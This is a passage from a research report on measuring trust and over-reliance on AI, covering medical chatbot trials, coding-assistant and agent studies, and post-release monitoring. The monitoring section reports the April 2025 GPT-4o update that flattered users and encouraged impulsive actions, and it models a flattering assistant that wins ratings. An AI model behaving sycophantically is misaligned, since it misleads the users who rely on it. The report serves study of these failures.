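### Exam questions and simulated patients

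Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted these results, starting with MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They took 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of people who had used that model. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.

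The exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios users would find hard. Some of this may be noise, as there were only ten questions about bleeding on the brain and six about tinnitus. With ten questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 25 points. The size of the gap is better evidence against the exam than the weak correlation is. An exam question supplies the important facts and a short list of answers, so it can't test whether the user mentions those facts or picks the right suggestion from a conversation.

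The researchers then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o and ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in all. Like the simulated customers in the last section, these simulated patients did better than people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

The simulated patients' results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, their choice of care was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. When one scenario's simulated score for the level of care was ten points higher than another's, the human score was only two or three points higher. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions showed no relationship.

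The simulated patients' 57.3% is close to the 56.3% the models achieved alone. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had access to the whole scenario. The researchers told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, but it still had that knowledge, and alone it chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time. A simulator like this can pass on the important symptoms and recognise a good suggestion, both of which people found difficult.

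Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, argues in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. Testing with people needn't be very expensive. The 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although doctors' time and other costs would add to that.

### Old models and invented symptoms

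All three models in the trial are now out of date. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, said the company had phased out its model from the trial and that its newer ones were significantly better at health questions. That is plausible, but more medical knowledge could hardly have improved the naming of conditions, since the old models already identified conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. To do better, newer models would have to ask better questions, make fewer wrong suggestions or explain the right ones more clearly.

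They had more room to improve on the level of care. Yet *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. The test used written cases, so users' omissions can't explain the errors. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who helped run the Oxford trial says studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

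The invented scenarios are a more serious limitation. CNA quotes Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford University, as warning that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with a stomach ache knows where it hurts, whereas a participant had to find that detail in a text and decide to mention it. A real patient also has much more reason to persist than someone paid £2.25 to take part, though fear may make the patient's description of the symptoms less clear.

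These problems affected the control group too, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the percentages. But they may not have affected both groups equally. A hurried participant might send a chatbot only one vague sentence, while a hurried searcher might still find a full NHS page about the right condition. The doctors had also drafted the scenarios from official British clinical guidance, and the NHS website may describe these conditions in similar terms, which could have given the control group an advantage that people with less typical symptoms wouldn't have.

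The researchers used the models through an API, without the hidden instructions of a commercial chat product. The Decoder calls this a limitation because such instructions can make a chatbot more supportive. However, Wang and colleagues found slightly lower benchmark scores in chat products than through the API, so it isn't clear that using the API put the models at a disadvantage.

The percentages also don't show how often real health conversations go wrong, because the test set is balanced across ten scenarios, so bleeding on the brain appears as often as a cold.

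### Newer chatbots and real patients

A Google experiment with real symptoms suggests that better questioning can recover some of the missing information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to US users of the Fitbit health app, without payment. They randomly assigned people to five versions, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user about the symptoms before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

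The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a professional. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions 77.5% of the time when the chatbot asked the standard questions doctors learn, and 72.1% when it chose its own. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance, so getting enough information may matter more than asking particular questions.

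Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. The doctors couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a consultation. Fewer than one participant in ten reported a professional diagnosis, and some of those reports may have been wrong. More importantly for comparison with the Oxford trial, the researchers scored the chatbot's suggestions but not what participants believed or did afterwards. Better interviews may give a chatbot the information it needs without making users more likely to believe its correct suggestions or act on them.

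*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with patients who had an urgent appointment at a Boston practice. AMIE interviewed each patient up to five days before the appointment while a doctor watched. For 98 patients, the researchers compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses with the final diagnosis in the medical record eight weeks later. The study has since appeared in The Lancet, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

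The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among the first three suggestions in 75% and at the top in 56%. Independent doctors rated AMIE's lists and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the patients' own clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. These results are much better than the Oxford trial's, and they come from newer models and people with real symptoms.

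The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations for safety reasons, but by the rule of three the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%. They added a clarification or correction on three occasions, though Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six.

The study by Brodeur and colleagues had no control group, and its patients didn't face the hardest choice in the Oxford trial, because clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care and everyone had an appointment. The study therefore shows that a chatbot can collect a useful history for a doctor, but not whether a person alone at home would make a better decision with a chatbot's help.

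*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues, who looked at what care patients intended to seek and what they actually sought after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Breda and colleagues' results suggest that a dedicated symptom checker may do better than an open-ended chat because it asks the questions.

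### Failed communication or over-trust

A user who names the wrong condition may have trusted a wrong suggestion, or may never have received or noticed the right one. The Oxford trial has much better evidence for this second explanation, failed communication, than for excessive trust. If users had believed everything the chatbots told them, about two thirds of their final answers would have included a relevant condition. The measured loss came largely from users leaving out correct suggestions, whereas people in Jones and colleagues' experiments often accepted wrong answers from a persuasive assistant.

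Bean and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their chosen level of care. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group, and users of Command R+ were less confident. All four groups chose equally well, so there is no sign that using a chatbot made people overconfident about this choice.

One result does suggest over-trust. After the scenarios, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing care and had named relevant conditions less often. But people may recommend a chatbot because it is quick or pleasant to use, and users of the other two models were no more willing than the control group to recommend one. Brodeur and colleagues' patients also viewed AI more favourably after talking to AMIE, before their appointment could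 confirm or contradict its suggestions. However, they had just spoken to the supervising doctor, and AMIE's suggestions were usually good, so their improved opinion may have been justified.

The trial's evidence on over-trust is weakest for the level of care, where a mistake can do the most harm. The count of what chatbots mentioned across all the conversations covers conditions but not advice about where to go, so it can't show how many people stayed at home because a chatbot told them to, or how many ignored good advice to go to hospital. A future trial could ask each person, straight after the conversation, what the chatbot had recommended. This would distinguish people who misunderstood the recommendation from those who relied on the chatbot too much because they understood bad advice and followed it.

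## Programming assistants: trust after an hour, ten days and months

Programmers can check an AI system's answers more easily than patients can, because they can run the code. If it crashes or fails a test, they know within seconds that something is wrong. But running the code reveals only some problems. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that works today may be hard to change later.

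### A lecture and a ten-day project

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that suggests code in the editor and answers questions in a chat window. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) tracked how much 71 students on an advanced software engineering course in San Diego trusted it. About half had never used Copilot. The students rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before a lecture, at the end of it, and after a ten-day project.

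In the 80-minute lecture, the instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot and pointed out some of its mistakes. Students then spent 13 minutes using it to understand and change a small feature of IDLE, a beginners' code editor with about 23,500 lines of code. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a menu option that jumps from a function's name to its definition. A solution needs only about 30 new lines, but students had to find the right places among 128 files.

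| Statement (shortened) | Before | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what Copilot will do because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
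| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| **Average of the six** | **2.71** | **2.99** | **3.16** |

The average rose both times, but nearly half of the total rise came from the first statement, which is about understanding Copilot. Someone who understands a system better may expect more mistakes from it. The rating for overall trust rose by only 0.19, and neither step of that rise was statistically significant. On average, students also continued to disagree with the statement closest to over-trust, that they believed output they weren't certain about.

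The researchers also asked students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49.3% said it had risen and 16.9% that it had fallen. After the project, 39.4% said it had risen and 36.6% that it had fallen.

The first question was about change since the start of the lecture, and the second was about change since the start of the project. The 36.6% who reported less trust over the project therefore did not necessarily end up trusting Copilot less than they did before the course. More than half of them (14 of 26) had said after the lecture that their trust had risen, so some may have ended up where they began. Slightly more students reported a rise over the project than a fall (28 compared with 26), which fits the small increase in the average.

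Of the 26 students whose trust fell during the project, 14 mentioned wrong code from Copilot, and 14 said it needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. Eight said it couldn't find the right code to change. One student gave it the entire code base and asked repeatedly which file controlled the menu, then had to find the file without its help.

A 13-minute exercise offers few chances to see such failures. The project was both longer and harder, so the study can't separate the effect of more use from that of harder requests. The difficulty may well have mattered more. For example, the imaginary system from the start of this report fails on 1% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, so one hard request is as likely to reveal an error as about 50 easy ones.

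Shah and colleagues did not measure how often Copilot was right for each student, so they can't tell whose trust became better calibrated.

### A task that takes 100 minutes

Experienced developers can misjudge these tools too, even when they check the code carefully. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 developers. On average, they had worked on their open-source project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

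The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table scales the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
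|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so using AI probably slowed the developers down. After months of work, they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. The measured effect itself comes from hours they reported for each task. But a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, so she never finds out how long the other way would have taken. Comparing her averages would hardly help, because each developer did only about eight tasks with AI and seven without. If task lengths had a standard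 deviation of two hours (an invented figure), the difference between her two averages would have a standard error of about an hour, while a 19% slowdown on a two-hour task is only 23 minutes.

The developers misjudged the benefit of AI more than the correctness of its code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although the trial didn't test this.

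The sixteen programmers were not typical, because they were experts working on projects they knew thoroughly. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they were most familiar with, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

### A second trial and its missing tasks

The tools have also improved a great deal since early 2025. METR started a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

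Neither result rules out a small slowdown, but METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

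The missing tasks could hide a large benefit. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on three of ten equally long tasks and 10% on the other seven. The average saving is 25%, but if developers hold back the first three tasks, the trial will measure 10%. But METR knows only that developers expected AI to help a lot with the missing tasks, and developers in the first trial were wrong, on average, about how much AI would help.

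So the 19% slowdown should not be quoted as a fact about current tools. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but the size of the speedup is uncertain, and developers now have newer models.

Other estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people also use AI for quick extras that matter little, such as a dashboard for data they could read without one.

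METR's employees gave lower answers than any other group in the survey, which METR tentatively attributes to their memory of the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Enthusiasts may also be overrepresented, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

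Records of work avoid some of the problems with memory. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven technical staff to estimate time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the benefit, partly because people who finish the tasks they give to AI ten times faster don't necessarily create ten times as much value.

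### Twenty-seven plus fifty-six

People also overestimate the benefit on tasks that take a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three experiments with a total of 2,691 people. Most of the tasks were unrelated to programming, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist.

The first experiment, described earlier, found that people use AI more often than they expect to. One group predicted they would use it for 33% of the tasks, and a different group used it for 47%. Because the groups were different, the gap doesn't show how far any one person misjudged their own use.

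In the second experiment, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, which could be due to chance. They predicted their own unaided time quite well (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds when it took 86. Much of the difference came from writing the request, which took 49 seconds on average. On the easier versions, using AI was ten seconds slower than working alone.

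AI reduced the effort people reported by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 they had expected. Someone who would rather paste a question than think about it may therefore be making a reasonable choice, even if pasting takes a few seconds longer.

In the third experiment, experience with AI made people's judgement worse. The researchers randomly assigned participants to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to believe that the tasks were faster to do alone. Two tasks is very little experience, and some people may have stayed with the method they had just used. But like METR's developers, these participants had no way to compare their own times with and without AI.

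### Letting the agent run

A *coding agent* works through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands, so a user has to decide which actions to allow as well as which code to keep. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can approve everything automatically.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

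Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. This explanation is reasonable, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many bad actions users stop. If one turn in 1,000 included a dangerous command, users could interrupt 9% of turns and still miss every dangerous one. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

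The curves may also partly reflect which users kept using the agent. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start, and those who lost trust in it may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. The actions included reading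 secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet.

Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). Because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the difference remained.

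A developer can lose data through a single command that leaves no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards doesn't replace checking the command. But approving commands without close review isn't over-reliance when the agent is working on a copy of the project and has no access to anything valuable, because closely reviewing every command would waste time.

### Why approval rises

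A rise in automatic approval may therefore mean that the agent has earned more trust, that users have become too trusting, or that they are giving the agent different work. A change of work alone could produce numbers like Anthropic's. Suppose a developer approves everything automatically in 10% of sessions on her company's main product and 50% of sessions on small scripts for her own use. If scripts grow from a quarter of her sessions to three quarters, her overall rate rises from 20% to 40%, although she trusts the agent no more than before on either kind of work.

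Anthropic has some evidence that users' trust in Claude Code is justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic's staff aren't typical users, and the company also suggests that people may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-trust in how people review *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project that someone checks before they become part of it. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the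 earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth.

Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter either, so they probably hadn't become easier to review.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers stopped looking closely after many good experiences. They note that the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most. But justified trust would produce the same pattern, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to change, and better code needs fewer changes. The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Their study shows that reviewers changed how they treated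 agents' work, but not whether that change was a mistake.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could follow the same users over time and sort their sessions by type of task. If the rate of automatic approval stayed level within each type, a change in the mix of tasks would explain the overall rise. If the rate rose within a type, the researcher would need to know how often the agent made mistakes on that type of task and how many of those mistakes reached the finished work.

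For example, if an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of sessions and its user catches 80% of these mistakes, two get through per 100 sessions. Later she checks less and catches only half. If the agent's error rate has fallen to 3%, 1.5 mistakes get through per 100 sessions, and she was right to check less. If it has fallen only to 6%, three get through. Her approval rate could be the same in both cases.

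### Self-reports, acceptance rates and later defects

Trust is an attitude, so self-reports are the most direct way to measure it, which is why Shah and colleagues chose a questionnaire over acceptance rates. People are less reliable judges of how much time they saved, and they can also misreport their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study of code review in which reviewers' behavior differed from their stated intentions. Wu and colleagues' survey also relied on self-reports to measure careful review, so careful reviewers may be less common than it suggests.

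Acceptance rates measure reliance, but they depend on both the quality of the suggestions and how carefully the user checks them. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions are right. A careful developer who accepts 80% of the right ones and 8% of the wrong ones has an acceptance rate of 44%. A careless developer who accepts 44% of everything has the same rate. About 9% of the suggestions the careful developer accepts are wrong, compared with 50% for the careless one.

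Defects found later come closest to showing whether trust was justified, because they reveal errors that the developer accepted. They take months to appear, and someone has to notice them and trace them to the right change. Defect counts also miss code that works but is badly organised. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. People write faulty and bloated code too, so defect counts for AI-written changes should be compared with those for similar changes written by hand.

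The comparison also has to be large. Suppose 2% of changes written by hand and 3% of AI-written ones need a repair within six months. A company would need about 3,800 changes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A single developer might take years to make that many changes, and by then she would be using a different assistant.

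## Monitoring after release: what it can detect and what it misses

A company can change a chatbot for all its users at once, so a new fault can reach millions of people before anyone has studied it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

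According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's hidden instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

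Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts without any users. It also did well in an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

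The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first and to announce even small changes. These reforms are sensible, but OpenAI published no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a closer look at the same data would have revealed the fault.

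The size of the full release may help explain why the fault surfaced so quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 100,000 had written a complaint (an invented figure), OpenAI would have received about 5,000 complaints in a week. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would have had about a 90% chance of producing none. But users complain only about what bothers them, so a fault they like or don't notice could last much longer.

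### Ratings that rise with the error rate

People rate an answer on qualities they can judge, such as whether it is clear, friendly and in line with their own view. They often can't tell whether it is right. Suppose a user asks 100 questions that she already has opinions on, and 20 of those opinions are wrong. She gives a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agree with her and 60% of answers that don't.

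| | Honest assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with her | 80 | 100 |
| Thumbs-up | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 20 |

The flattering assistant gets better ratings but gives 20 more wrong answers. A larger A/B test would only measure the four-point gain in ratings more precisely. The problem is worse if the developer also trains the model on ratings, because they are then no longer an independent check.

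Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that sycophancy raises satisfaction while making systems less reliable, but they rely on other people's work and ran no test of their own. Wang and colleagues still found sycophancy in a chat product in 2026. Users may not object to it, because people who get no feedback, like some of the students in Jones and colleagues' study, don't easily learn to distrust a bad assistant.

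Ratings are still worth collecting because they can reveal errors that users recognise. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who trusts a wrong answer has no reason to mark it down, so ratings can't reveal over-trust. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people discover their mistakes later, but those who never do can stay satisfied for years.

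### Asking users and reading their conversations

Researchers can also ask users the same questions about trust every few weeks. Repeated ratings detect changes in attitude, such as a drop after a bad update or one group losing confidence while the average stays level. But a rise from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale could be over-trust or a fair response to a better product, so researchers also need to know how well the system performs.

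*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that attempts this comparison during use. The chatbot estimates the user's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, giving about 85% of the weight to whether she accepts the answers and 15% to her own ratings. It then subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, it reports over-trust and displays a warning.

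The estimate of trustworthiness is the weak part because it starts from a general benchmark score, which a human observer then adjusts by judgement without measuring whether the answers are correct. Suppose a system scores 90% on a benchmark but is right about employment contracts only 60% of the time. The program would initially classify a lawyer with a trust score of 0.85 as well calibrated, although she trusts the system far too much for this work.

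Ding and colleagues recognise this flaw, which they found by analysing 144 steps from 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. They also report that correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust where they observed such a correction. Six successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. A correction could also narrow the gap by raising the estimate for the system without making the user more careful.

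An auditor who checks a random sample of conversations can find common errors and estimate how often they occur. The auditor can also find errors in answers that users rated highly. But a transcript rarely shows whether the user believed an answer, checked it elsewhere or ignored it.

She may also miss harm that builds up over many conversations. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and an auditor would pass it. But over several weeks, the replies could make it harder for the user to consider other explanations.

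Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. They also note that a record of rising use and rising loneliness doesn't show which caused which, since lonely people may use an assistant more. Reading whole histories instead of single answers would help an auditor notice such cases, but the auditor would still need to study the users to learn whether the assistant had harmed them.

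*Oversampling* makes audits more efficient when errors are concentrated in a few kinds of request. Auditors include those requests in the sample at well above their share of real use, then reweight the results to reflect that share. This detects rare but serious failures that a random sample would probably miss. But auditors can oversample only the kinds of request that they already suspect and have a way to find. For example, a filter that searches for "chest pain" will miss a message from a user who writes that her heart feels funny.

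### Ninety-six known errors

None of these methods yet measures over-reliance itself. For that, a researcher needs to know how often users accept output that is wrong, and only wrong outputs can tell her. If she finds *n* errors and users accepted a share *a* of them, the 95% margin of error on that share is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when *a* is one half, so she can plan for that case. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* has to be 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 errors. Cutting the margin to 5 points requires four times as many errors. The number of outputs she must check to find those errors depends on how often the system is wrong.

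| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to check, ±10 points | Outputs to check, ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 3,840 |
| 2.95% | about 3,250 | about 13,000 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |

Over-reliance is harder to detect when a system makes fewer errors, because researchers can only observe how users respond to errors when errors occur. At a 1% error rate, a researcher has to check about 9,600 outputs to find 96 errors.

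Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats each error as independent. Some users are more careful than others, so one person's responses to errors tend to be alike. If each user in the sample received eight errors and the correlation between one person's responses was 0.2, the researcher would need 2.4 times as many errors, or about 230.

The checkers also make mistakes. If they catch 80% of the errors and wrongly flag 1% of the correct outputs, they will flag 77 real errors and 95 correct answers among 9,600 outputs. More than half of the flagged outputs would then be correct answers that users were right to accept, so the researcher would overestimate over-reliance. The same problem of low prevalence gave radiologists thousands of false marks. A second check of the 172 flagged outputs would remove most of the false flags with little extra work, but it wouldn't find the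 19 missed errors, which are probably the ones users also find hardest to spot.

Detecting a change takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of noticing that users have gone from accepting 50% of errors to accepting 60%, the researcher needs about 390 errors from each period. At a 1% error rate, that means checking about 39,000 outputs before the change and 39,000 after it.

Oversampling hard requests can reduce the work. In the imaginary system from the start of this report, hard requests fail 40% of the time, so 240 of them should contain 96 errors. However, the result applies only to hard requests. If users accept 80% of the errors on hard requests and 30% of those on easy ones, they accept about 64% of all errors, but a researcher who checked only hard requests would report 80%. To measure the 30% equally well, she would need to check 9,600 easy requests.

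### Short studies and unchecked logs

A short study can reveal little about over-reliance on a good system because the system makes so few errors. If 30 people each make 30 requests in an afternoon and 1% of the answers are wrong, the study will include about nine errors. An estimate of the share of errors people accept would then be uncertain by roughly 33 percentage points either way.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 systems built on language models and presented at conferences from 2022 to 2024. Only five of the papers had more than 30 participants, and only two studied people using the system in real life, one for three days and the other for over six months. Of the 25 papers that measured the effect on users with numbers, eight used only users' own ratings. Most of these researchers were presenting a new system, so they weren't trying to measure over-reliance, but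 few other studies of these systems measure it either.

People's behaviour in a short study may also differ from their usual behaviour. Ma and colleagues warn of the *novelty effect*, a temporary change in behaviour because a tool is new. It could make people more enthusiastic about the tool than they will be later, or more cautious. An hour in a laboratory can't show how the effect fades.

Companies have logs that cover months of use and millions of people, so sample size isn't a problem. But even logs this large can't show over-reliance without ground truth about which outputs were wrong. Suppose users accept 950 of 1,000 outputs, and ten of the 1,000 are wrong, but nobody knows which. The overall acceptance rate is 95% whether users accepted all ten errors or none of them. In the first case they accepted 940 of the 990 correct outputs (94.9%), and in the second they accepted 950 (96.0%).

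Logs do show changes in behaviour that deserve a closer look, such as the rising approval of coding agents' work.

### Waiting for outcomes and planting errors

Outcome follow-up supplies the missing ground truth by recording what happened afterwards, as cancer registries do for mammograms. It can detect errors that neither the system nor the user noticed at the time. Its main weakness is delay, because the product may have changed by the time the results arrive. Someone also has to link each outcome to the right output, and bad outcomes can have other causes. For example, a company's sales may fall after it follows a chatbot's advice even if the advice was good.

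Monitoring can't detect a mistake if the outcome that would reveal it never happens. If a bank rejects an applicant because a program rated her as a poor risk, the bank will never learn whether she would have repaid the loan. Follow-up would reveal only the program's mistakes about people who got loans.

The quickest way to collect known errors is to plant them. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener reacts. A researcher who plants errors in an AI system's output needs only 96, one per user, to get the same precision as from 9,600 checked outputs. Because she knows when each error appeared, she can also see whether the user checked it, corrected it or passed it on.

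Planted errors show how people respond to the errors that the researcher thought of. If these are easier to spot than real ones, users will seem more careful than they are. Planting errors frequently also changes how users behave, because people search more carefully when they expect to find something, as the luggage experiments showed. Adding one error to every 100 outputs of a system with a 1% error rate roughly doubles the number of errors users meet. Adding one per 1,000 would raise the rate only to about 1.1%, but collecting 96 planted errors would then take about 96,000 outputs. These could be ordinary outputs that nobody checks, so a busy product could still do this with little extra work.

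The ethical limits on planting errors are tighter than the statistical ones. A planted error deliberately deceives people and could hurt someone who relies on it. Planting one in a driver's steering or in advice to a patient at home is hard to justify, because nobody could be sure of correcting it in time. It is easier to justify in a hospital's practice session or when a coding agent works on a copy of a project, because the researcher can reveal the error before it has any effect.

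Users should agree beforehand that some outputs may contain planted errors, and should be told promptly about each one. Knowing about the errors will probably make users check more than they normally would, so over-reliance will look rarer than it is. It would therefore be worrying if users accepted many planted errors even after the warning, but a low acceptance rate would be less reassuring than it would be without one.

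### Months of use at work and at university

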